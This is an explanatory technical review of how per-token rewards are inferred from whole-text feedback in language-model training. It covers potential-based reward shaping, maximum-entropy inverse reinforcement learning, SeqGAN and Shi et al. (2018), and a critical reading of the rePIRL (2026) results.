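# Inferring per-token rewards from whole-text feedback, and the link to inverse reinforcement learning

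## Whole-text labels, per-token decisions and inverse reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the people and programs that judge its writing mostly judge the finished text. For example, a rater prefers one answer to another, or a checker marks a solution right or wrong. Each judgement gives one number for hundreds or thousands of token choices, so anyone training the model on it needs a way to decide how much each choice contributed. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem credit assignment. A token reward is the number a method assigns to one token choice, given the text before it.

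Some methods start from a model trained to score whole texts and divide each text's score among its tokens. Others, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), start from texts that people wrote and infer a reward under which writing them would have been a good choice. In both cases, infinitely many assignments of reward to tokens fit the evidence about whole texts.

The problem has grown as responses have become longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the typical response in 2022 and 2023 training at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on a set of competition mathematics problems. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had found 56 language-model methods whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit.

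### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and a reward. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, apply the description to text. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens produced so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends the token to the prefix, so with $s_t$ for the prefix at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the token that follows it,

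$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t .$$

The policy is the language model, which gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each next token $a$ after a prefix $s$. Writing stops at a special end token or when the model reaches its length limit. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the state has to be the whole prefix, because the rest of the text depends on more than the latest token.

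The transition is deterministic. Adding "bad" to "The food was not", for example, always gives the same new prefix. Text also branches like a tree, in that only one sequence of tokens leads from a given prompt to a given prefix. A chess position, by contrast, can arise by many routes. These two properties make the mathematics below much simpler than it is for a robot or a taxi. They hold when a model writes without interruption. Once a model calls tools or browses the web, as Zhang notes, the reply depends on the outside environment and the transition is no longer deterministic.

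A coarser description treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. Chan and colleagues observe that much earlier work on learning from human feedback took this approach. It is a consistent way to set up training, but it has no individual token decisions to reward.

Three quantities need separate names. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ belongs to one step. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the text,

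$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r(s_i, a_i),$$

where $T$ is the last step. The value of a prefix, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from it when a stated policy $\pi$ continues it. Suppose a checker pays 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, at the last token only. In a correct solution the reward is 0 at every earlier token, while the return is 1 at all of them. If the model finishes a certain half-written solution correctly six times in ten, the value of that prefix is 0.6, and it would be different for a stronger model.

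The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after adding token $a$ to prefix $s$. The advantage $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice. It is probably the closest thing in standard theory to "how much this token helped", though it is always defined relative to the policy that writes the rest of the text.

### Four kinds of label

The four kinds of whole-text label are classes, scores, preferences and authorship. A class is a category such as "positive" or "toxic". A score may come from a person, an automatic measure or a check of the final answer. Before 2022, text-generation researchers often used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text. A preference ranks one text above another. With authorship, we know only that an expert wrote the text. Such a text is a demonstration, and it has no score and no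 worse text to compare it with.

A scorer is a trained model that turns a text into one number. A classifier is a scorer, since it outputs the probability of a class. So is a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences between whole texts. The usual way to train one, as Chan and colleagues set it out, assumes that each text has a hidden quality $\hat r$ and that a rater prefers text $y^W$ to text $y^L$ with probability

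$$P(y^W \succ y^L) = \frac{\exp \hat r(y^W)}{\exp \hat r(y^W) + \exp \hat r(y^L)} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible. The formula has no terms for individual tokens and uses only the difference in quality between the two texts. If they are equal, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the better text's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same constant to the quality of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant.

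### What a single final reward does to learning

When a scorer supplies the only reward, the token rewards are zero until the last step, which receives the whole score $R$. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a reward sparse. Its cost shows up in the policy gradient, the formula that tells a learner how to change the parameters $\theta$ of the model so that the expected return $J$ rises. When the model trains on its own samples, the version in Hao and colleagues reduces to

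$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the probability of token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$, and the return $G_t$ scales the step. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end, $G_t = R$ at every step, so the update gives the same weight to the decisive word and the comma after it.

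This is correct on average. Across all the texts that share the same prefix and the same next token, $R$ averages out to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, which is the right multiplier. But a model rarely produces the same long prefix twice, so in practice each decision gets a handful of samples at best, and each sample includes random variation from every other token in the text. If the score were the sum of 500 independent contributions of equal variance, one from each token, a token's own contribution would account for 1/500 of the variance in its multiplier, and the rest would be noise. Real contributions are neither equal nor independent, and some tokens matter enormously, but longer texts still dilute the contributions of individual tokens.

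Subtracting a baseline from the return helps somewhat. If the baseline $b(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix, $G_t - b(s_t)$ gives the same average gradient as $G_t$, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one and a uniform push on all of them cancels. A good baseline removes the part of the score that was predictable before the token appeared. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, but every token in an answer still receives the same advantage. Zhang calls this approximation crude but concedes that it works for shorter texts. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the value of each prefix, which gives each token its own baseline. According to Zhang, researchers still debate how good those estimates are.

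Most training from human preferences includes one genuine per-token reward, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Chan and colleagues write it as $-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model but contains no information about which tokens raised the score.

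### Two words and one score

A simple invented example shows the difficulty. A sentiment classifier scores texts from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), as follows.

| Text | Classifier's score (invented) |
|---|---|
| The food was | 0.5 |
| The food was not | 0.3 |
| The food was bad | 0.05 |
| The food was not bad | 0.7 |

Let "The food was" be the prompt, and let the model add "not" and then "bad". The finished text scores 0.7. If the two token rewards must add up to that score, the only condition on them is

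$$r(\text{not}) + r(\text{bad}) = 0.7 .$$

Every pair $(x,\ 0.7 - x)$ satisfies it. "Not" can get 0.7 and "bad" 0, or each can get 0.35. The pairs $(-0.2,\ 0.9)$ and $(10,\ -9.3)$ also work. For a text of 500 tokens, 499 of the numbers can take any value.

No number of labels on finished texts can determine $x$ if a token's reward may depend on the tokens before it. A label for "The food was not good" adds an equation, but it also adds an unknown, the reward for "good" after "not". The label of 0.05 for "The food was bad" fixes the reward for "bad" directly after "was", which is a different decision from "bad" after "not".

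The freedom disappears if each word must have one fixed reward regardless of context. Then "bad" has a reward of 0.05 and "not" must have a reward of 0.65, which makes "not" strongly positive wherever it appears. A method needs either a better assumption or information beyond the final score. A classifier can provide such information by scoring the unfinished sentences "The food was" and "The food was not". Methods that use these extra scores divide the 0.7 in different ways.

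### Splits that keep the same best policy

A return-preserving split divides a text's score among its tokens so that the token rewards add up to the original score. The sum matters because training maximises the total reward. If the token rewards for some texts add up to more than the original scores, training will favour those texts more than their scores justify.

A theorem from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell covers a closely related case. It concerns adding rewards to a task to guide the learner. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add to every step the reward

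$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Such potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the result. Work on text usually sets $\gamma = 1$, and then the proof takes one line. Along any text the added rewards sum to

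$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Set the potential of every finished text to zero, and the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, a constant that depends on the prompt. All answers to the prompt shift by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is best after.

Bahrpeyma requires that the potential at the end not depend on the actions that led there. The usual choice is zero for every finished text. The condition matters for text because a potential equal to the number of tokens written so far, with no reset at the end, would reward the model for length.

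In the example, the sparse rewards are 0 for "not" and 0.7 for "bad". If the prefix "The food was not" has potential $x$ and everything else has potential zero, the shaped rewards are $x$ and $0.7 - x$, which covers every split found above. The same holds for texts of any length because prefixes form a tree, so each prefix has only one history. The total reward assigned so far is therefore a function of the prefix and can serve as the potential. This means that every return-preserving split is potential-based shaping if each token's share depends only on the token and its prefix. If an early token's share depends on later words, the total assigned so far is no longer a function of the prefix, and the proof does not apply as it stands.

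Under such a split, the return from "not" onwards is still $x + (0.7 - x) = 0.7$, and only the weight on "bad" changes, to $0.7 - x$. Hao and colleagues prove the general version, that shaping shifts the return at each step by a number that depends on the prefix, as a baseline does. A learner that uses full returns therefore gets the same average gradient from every such split. A good split can still reduce noise, and it can help learners that look only a short way ahead, for which the timing of a reward matters.

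*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2018), a method for tasks with delayed rewards, uses the choice of potential that removes most of the noise. It trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence of steps, works out how much each step contributed to the prediction, and divides the return among the steps accordingly. In the ideal case, each step's reward already includes its full effect on the expected return, so the expected future reward after every step is zero. For text, that means rewarding each token with the change in value it caused, $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$, which equals its advantage. The learner can then use the immediate reward and ignore the rest of the text. On an artificial task in which the reward arrived 10 to 35 steps late, RUDDER needed between about 3,100 and 4,100 training episodes on average, whatever the delay. As the delay grew, Monte Carlo learning,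 which uses full returns, went from about 10,900 episodes to about 50,500, and Q-learning went from 66,000 to 383,000. The task was small, and its steps' contributions were far easier to predict than those of tokens in prose.

The theorem also concerns only the best policy, and real training stops well short of that. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Wiewiora (2003) that, for Q-learning on small problems with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with $\Phi$ as its initial estimate. In that setting, a poor potential gives the learner a poor initial estimate that it must correct. A potential that changes during training can also cause problems, because the shaping terms cancel only if each state's potential has the same value when the text arrives there and when it leaves. A frozen scorer, which isn't retrained while the policy learns, avoids this problem if the potential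 is just its score for the prefix.

### Rewards behind observed behaviour

Demonstrations come without a score to divide among tokens. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell (2000) formulated in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and learns a policy.

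Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under that reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number keeps the same optimal policies, and so does shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the reward remains undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell used heuristics that pick the one under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

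The remedy that most work on text has inherited is a different one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the idea that the demonstrator always does the best thing. They looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrations on average in certain measured features, and among all such distributions chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing further. In a deterministic setting the result has a simple form. For a text $y$ written in answer to a prompt $x$ it reads

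$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\!\Bigl(\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A text's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two texts with equal totals are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a text about 2.7 times as likely. A writer who obeyed this rule with the totals in the example would produce "The food was not bad" about 1.9 times as often as "The food was bad". The zero reward no longer explains everything, because it now predicts that all texts are equally common. Bradley-Terry has the same exponential form, restricted to a choice between two texts.

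Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 cabs. On held-out trips, the route their model considered most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The next-best method reached 77.7%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The 1.1-point lead is small, but they report that it is statistically significant.

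For text, their comparison with that rival matters more than the percentages. The rival model sets the probability of each action by the best path that follows it. At a fork, one turn might lead to a single good route and the other to two equally good routes. The maximum-entropy model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the second turn gets two thirds. The rival gives each turn a half, so the two routes after the second turn get a quarter each. A language model also chooses one step at a time, so a maximum-entropy account of it has to count every continuation that could follow a token, not only the best one.

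The count fits into one term. Define the soft value $V(s)$ of a prefix as the logarithm of the sum, over all ways to finish the text, of the exponential of the reward still to come. The probability of a token is the share of that sum that lies behind it. Taking logarithms gives an identity that Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

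The log-probability of a token equals its reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the soft value. So the log-probabilities from a model of how experts write are already one reward that explains the experts' writing. This is true however good or bad the text is, because under the maximum-entropy assumption frequency is the only evidence of quality. A cliché that experts often use therefore gets a high reward.

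Summed over a text, the identity makes the total reward equal to $\log P(y \mid x)$ plus a constant for the prompt. A complete record of how often a writer produces every possible text would therefore fix the totals up to that constant, but not how they are divided among the tokens, so the demonstrator's reward for "not" is as undetermined as the classifier's was. Li and colleagues describe this ambiguity by stating that the reward is unique only up to potential-based shaping.

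In other fields, researchers can narrow the choice of reward function by watching the same agent in several settings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) cites Cao and colleagues among those who found that combining behaviour from multiple tasks reduces ambiguity. This helps little with text, because each new prompt starts a new tree with its own unknown rewards, and the only action in every tree is to append a token.

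## Learning a reward and a text generator in turns: Shi et al. (2018) and rePIRL (2026)

The maximum-entropy formula divides by $Z$, a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and sentences of 20 words, that sum has about $10^{74}$ terms, too many to compute directly. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi et al., 2018) estimates the effect of $Z$ with samples from a generator, a policy network that learns to write sentences with a high total reward. A second network learns a reward for each token from sentences that people wrote, and the two networks train in turns.

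### SeqGAN and its discriminator

Shi and colleagues wanted to improve on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly. This doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete, so a token such as "bad" can't be changed slightly.

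Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around the problem with reinforcement learning. Their discriminator $D$ reads a finished text and outputs the probability that it is real, and this probability is the only reward. To judge a token in the middle of a text, SeqGAN lets the generator complete the text $N$ times and averages the results:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\bigl(y^{(n)}\bigr),$$

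where each $y^{(n)}$ is a full text that begins with $s_t + a_t$. At the last token there is nothing left to complete, and the estimate is just $D(y)$. Each token therefore gets its own multiplier in the policy gradient, at the price of $N$ extra completions for every token before the last.

Yu and colleagues first train the generator by maximum likelihood, that is, next-token prediction on real texts. They then alternate between updating the generator with some policy-gradient steps and training the discriminator again on equal numbers of real and newly generated texts.

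Shi and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. A very accurate discriminator gives almost every generated text a score near zero, which leaves the generator little to learn from. Generators also tend to produce only a few safe patterns, which GAN researchers call mode collapse. Shi and colleagues hoped to fix the first problem with a reward at every token and the second with a bonus for variety.

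### The reward network's turn

A small feed-forward network takes a prefix and a next token and outputs a reward $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The total reward of a text $y$ is the sum

$$R_\phi(y) = \sum_t r_\phi(s_t,a_t),$$

and under the maximum-entropy assumption the text has probability $P_\phi(y) = \exp(R_\phi(y))/Z$. Training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the real sentences as probable as possible. For $N$ real sentences, the average log-probability is

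$$J(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_\phi(y_n) - \log Z .$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average gradient of the reward over texts drawn from $P_\phi$ itself. The full gradient is therefore a difference of two averages:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\phi}\bigl[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)\bigr].$$

The first term raises the reward of real texts, and the second lowers the reward of texts that the current reward makes likely. When the distribution defined by the reward matches the distribution of real texts, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

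Drawing texts from $P_\phi$ is slow, so Shi and colleagues draw $M$ texts $y'_j$ from the generator and correct for the mismatch. This technique is known as importance sampling. Each generated text gets a weight

$$w_j \propto \frac{\exp(R_\phi(y'_j))}{\pi_\theta(y'_j)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y'_j)$ is the probability that the generator writes that text. The second average then becomes $\sum_j w_j \nabla_\phi R_\phi(y'_j) / \sum_j w_j$. A text counts for more if the reward makes it likely but the generator rarely writes it.

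Suppose the reward network gives "The food was not bad" a total of 0.7 and "The food was bad" a total of 0.05, and the generator writes the two equally often. Each sample of the first sentence gets 1.9 times the weight of a sample of the second, so the first sentence accounts for 66% of the average. The correction works well here because the totals are close. If the totals of two equally probable texts differed by 5, one would get 148 times the weight of the other, and a single sample could dominate a batch.

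The real sentences still provide no evidence for dividing a text's total reward among its tokens in one way rather than another. The split that training produces depends on the network's architecture, its initial parameters and the path training happens to take. Shi and colleagues did not check whether the individual token rewards made sense.

### The generator's turn

The generator's objective is the expected total reward plus the entropy $H$ of its own distribution over texts:

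$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\bigl[R_\phi(y)\bigr] + H(\pi_\theta) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, P_\phi) + \log Z .$$

Without the entropy term, the best generator would write the single highest-reward sentence forever. With it, the best generator writes each sentence as often as $P_\phi$ says it should. In the policy gradient of Shi and colleagues, the multiplier on a token is

$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - 1 .$$

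The term $-\log \pi_\theta$ is larger for rarer tokens, which pushes the generator towards variety. The $-1$ cancels on average, like any constant baseline.

This formula omits the $-\log \pi_\theta$ terms of all later tokens, which an exact derivation from the stated objective would include. Those terms reward a token for leaving more varied continuations open. Without them, the update gives a token that leads to two of three equally good sentences a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3, as the rival taxi-route model does.

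$V(s_{t+1})$ is the reward still to come. Shi and colleagues estimate it by sampling completions, much as SeqGAN does, so both methods give every token a separate multiplier. This makes the difference between a "dense" and a "sparse" reward smaller than it first appears. SeqGAN's score also covers the tokens before step $t$, but they affect the score equally for every choice at step $t$ and so act as a baseline.

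A larger difference may be the scale of the reward. SeqGAN's discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, so two bad texts can both score almost exactly 0. The total $R_\phi$ has no lower bound, so it can still rank them.

The generator is first trained by maximum likelihood, and then training alternates between the two networks. Shi and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the training schedule. Training the reward network more in each round gave better results, and they settled on a 10 to 1 ratio of reward training to generator training. Pretraining worked best with 50 passes through the data for texts of length 20, but only 10 for length 40.

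### What the 2018 experiments found

The first test used a synthetic task introduced by Yu and colleagues. A randomly initialised recurrent network, called the oracle, stands in for the true language and generates 10,000 training sequences. Because the oracle gives an exact probability for any sequence, researchers can score generated texts by their average negative log-likelihood under it, where lower is better. The strongest competing method was LeakGAN, in which the discriminator passes its internal features to the generator.

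For the second test, Shi and colleagues used COCO image captions, 80,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and computed BLEU in two directions. Forward BLEU compares each generated caption with the real ones and is meant to measure quality. Backward BLEU compares each real caption with the generated ones, so it falls if the generator misses many of the things people write.

| Method | Synthetic, length 20 (lower is better) | Synthetic, length 40 (lower is better) | COCO forward BLEU-4 | COCO backward BLEU-4 |
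|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 | 10.411 | 0.498 | 0.551 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 10.310 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 7.197 | 0.699 | 0.549 |
| Shi and colleagues | 6.913 | 7.083 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Real texts | 5.750 | 4.071 | 0.598 | 0.649 |

On the synthetic task, the new method beat LeakGAN by a small margin of about 0.12 at both lengths, and at length 40 both methods remained about 3 points worse than real sequences. On captions, LeakGAN won on forward BLEU, scoring well above the real captions. Shi and colleagues attributed this to mode collapse, since a generator that repeats safe phrases can score very well. Their method won on backward BLEU, but it also scored slightly above the real captions, so backward BLEU is an imperfect measure of variety. On sentences from IMDB film reviews, their method led on the combined score for quality and variety, with 0.350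 against LeakGAN's 0.337 for BLEU-4.

They also asked people whether sentences looked real. Each method supplied 20 sentences, and 20 people judged each one. On captions, people accepted 55.0% of the method's sentences and 54.3% of LeakGAN's, a difference of about 3 judgements in 400. On film reviews the gap was wider, at 46.3% against 38.5%. People accepted real captions 72.5% of the time and real reviews 69.8% of the time. With only 20 sentences per method, a few good or bad ones could account for much of the difference on reviews.

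Shi and colleagues credit the synthetic results to the reward at each step and suggest that the variety comes from the entropy bonus. Their experiments do not separate the two effects, because they vary only the length of pretraining and the ratio of reward training to generator training. Separating them would require testing one version with token rewards and no entropy bonus, and another with a single final reward and the bonus. The effect of the reward's unbounded scale would need its own comparison.

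The argument that the method prevents mode collapse is also weak. Shi and colleagues blame collapse partly on a term in the GAN objective, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| p_{\text{data}})$, which penalizes a generator for writing anything absent from the data. Their objective replaces $p_{\text{data}}$ with $P_\phi$, which is never exactly zero. But a probability of $10^{-30}$ discourages a text nearly as much as zero does, and the two objectives become more alike as the reward fits the data better.

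### The comparison with a cooler language model

With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the distribution defined by the reward would match real text, and the generator would match that distribution. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training would give the same result without a reward network. The more complicated method is therefore justified only if it beats maximum likelihood in practice, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

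Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed how in *Language GANs Falling Short*. A language model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by a temperature $\alpha$ before turning them into probabilities. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the samples become better but less varied. Changing $\alpha$ requires no training.

On the synthetic task at length 20, maximum likelihood scored 9.40 at temperature 1 in their comparison, against the 6.91 that Shi and colleagues had reported. The same language model scored 5.50 at temperature 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, both better than the 5.75 of the oracle's own sequences. The score is flawed because it ignores variety, so the model can score well at a temperature near zero even though it writes one sequence over and over.

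Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and variety together across a range of temperatures. On news sentences, a language model at temperature 0.8 had a BLEU-5 of 0.32, against 0.27 for LeakGAN. It was also more varied, with a Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much generated sentences overlap with one another, of 0.41 against 0.51. On COCO captions the two tied on BLEU-5 at 0.21, and the language model was again more varied, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.38 against 0.51. Maximum likelihood beat every reinforcement-learning GAN they tested, at every trade-off between quality and variety.

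They did not include Shi and colleagues' generator in this comparison and reported only its published synthetic score. Its caption results are still somewhat better than this episode suggests, since it beat the maximum-likelihood baseline on forward and backward BLEU at once. But Shi and colleagues did not vary the baseline's temperature, so we don't know how much of the lead would remain if they had.

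The closest thing to a test of the method's ingredients is a GAN that Caccia and colleagues built. They could turn on or off features from earlier work, including an entropy bonus and a loss at each step instead of one for the whole sequence. They tried 300 GAN configurations on each dataset and a sixth as many for maximum likelihood, which still performed better. The best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they stayed close to the maximum-likelihood model they started from.

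*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported closer results. Its generator, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure across temperatures, but the maximum-likelihood samples appeared more varied on another. All of these generators were tiny by later standards, and the one Shi and colleagues used for captions had 128 hidden units.

### Learning five weights in place of a network

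Ghosh, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?*, tried the same alternating scheme with a much simpler reward to turn a table of facts about a person or animal into a short description. The reward was a weighted sum of five interpretable measures, and IRL only had to learn the weights. Two measured whether the text covered the table's facts, two measured repetition and fluency, and the fifth was BLEU against the reference description.

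With a linear reward, the likelihood gradient for each weight is the average of the corresponding measure over expert descriptions minus its weighted average over generated ones. The weight increases as long as expert descriptions score higher on that measure than generated ones.

The generator can't match the experts' BLEU score, because the reference scores perfectly against itself and any other wording scores much lower, however good it is. The gap stayed large and the weights never converged. In the version with all five measures, BLEU received 0.65 of the total weight. Ghosh and colleagues then scaled down the experts' BLEU score during training. In a version with three measures, this cut BLEU's share from 0.72 to 0.45, but they concede that the procedure no longer optimises a fixed objective.

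IRL scored only slightly higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments used 4,623 examples for training and testing, and scored outputs by the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE. Maximum likelihood scored 30.40. The best ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline, which used BLEU alone as its reward, scored 34.17, and the best IRL version scored 34.38.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards carried over to new subjects, by having models trained on one category, such as politics or law, write descriptions for another. IRL beat fixed weights in three of the six pairs they report and lost in the other three. For example, it gained 2.6 points going from law to academia and lost 2.2 going from sports to academia. They suspect that the learned weights overfit to categories with unusual tables. A related method did better on a different task, generating programs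 from language. In *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021), human evaluators preferred its programs to those of a reinforcement-learning approach.

The BLEU problem can affect richer rewards too. IRL rewards whatever separates expert texts from generated ones, and that may have little to do with quality. A neural reward network can represent far more of these irrelevant differences than a weighted sum of five measures can.

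### rePIRL and rewards for reasoning

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the alternating scheme to improve already fluent language models at mathematics and programming. Its reward network is a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. Developers often train such models on labels for each step, which are expensive to collect. Wu and colleagues wanted to learn one from expert solutions alone.

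They began with two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and took 7,000 problems each for mathematics and coding. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which wrote four solutions per problem. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each question in a batch, and the program fetches the expert's solutions.
2. A checker marks each answer right or wrong.
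3. The reward model raises its average token reward on expert solutions and lowers it on the policy's wrong answers, using importance weights like those of Shi and colleagues.
4. The policy's correct answers join the expert solutions, so the reward model raises their rewards too.
5. The policy trains on the checker's verdict plus a small multiple of the learned reward (0.05 for the 3B model and 0.1 for the 4B model), with a small entropy bonus.

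The last step uses RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same question.

The maximum-entropy formula uses the sum of a text's token rewards, whereas the reward model's loss uses their average, so long answers do not count for more simply because they are long. Long answers can make the importance weights very uneven. If the policy gives two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens an average log-probability of $-0.3$ per token, their total log-probabilities are $-300$ and $-330$. Dividing by the policy's probability then favours the longer answer by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, unless the rewards offset the difference. Wu and colleagues don't report how evenly the weights are spread in practice, but they do report that replacing the weights with extra policy updates gave lower maths scores.

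Wu and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal. The method needs no step labels, no preferences between solutions and no access to the expert beyond its written solutions. It would work with solutions written by people. But the version used in their main experiments also needs a checker with access to the right answers, to sort the policy's attempts and to supply most of the reward. Many tasks outside mathematics and coding have no such checker.

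The main comparison covers five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The table below gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt for most of the methods.

| Method | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Imitating the expert's solutions | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Imitation, then RLOO with the checker | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
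| RLOO with the checker only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Step rewards from sampled completions | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME, which learns token rewards from the checker's verdicts | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the best average in every column. The comparison with imitation is the most interesting one for IRL. Training the 3B model to copy Claude's solutions cut its maths score from 28.4 to 20.6, yet the same solutions did no such harm when they were used to train a reward. A more careful imitation baseline might have done better, but the gap is large.

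The lead over plain RLOO is less secure. For the 3B model on mathematics, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points in the text, but their main table shows 1.8. A second table lists lower RLOO scores. These average 30.7, which would explain the 2.8, but the table still gives their average as 31.7. Most of the 1.8 points come from one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. rePIRL solved three of them (10.0%) and RLOO solved one (3.3%). The average gain on the other four maths benchmarks is 0.5 points.

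The results for the 4B model are stronger. Its maths gain is still about 2.5 points without AIME, and its score on the LeetCode benchmark rose from 46.1% to 52.2%. The learned reward also helped when Wu and colleagues replaced RLOO with PPO or GRPO. They give one figure per method and no spread across repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement is luck.

In one ablation, Wu and colleagues stopped adding the policy's own correct answers to the expert solutions. The 3B model's maths average fell to 31.7, the same as RLOO with no learned reward, so the expert solutions alone gave no gain on this average. AIME again accounts for most of the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the policy's answers to more stable training. Another likely reason is the shortcut problem. Claude's solutions differ from a 3B model's in style as well as correctness, so a reward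 model could separate the two by phrasing. Adding correct answers in the policy's own style makes that harder.

Wu and colleagues do not report the reverse experiment, which would use the policy's correct answers and no expert solutions. If that version did equally well, the learned reward's usefulness would come from the checker's labels, and rePIRL would be closer to training a classifier on right and wrong answers than to inferring an expert's reward. They did get similar results when they replaced Claude with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert, but that test still used expert solutions.

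It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment. The published algorithm computes a process score for every answer and then runs RLOO, but does not specify how to divide the score among the tokens. A learned reward could help just by ranking wrong answers, all of which a checker scores zero. None of the experiments test whether the learned reward is low at the tokens where a solution goes wrong.

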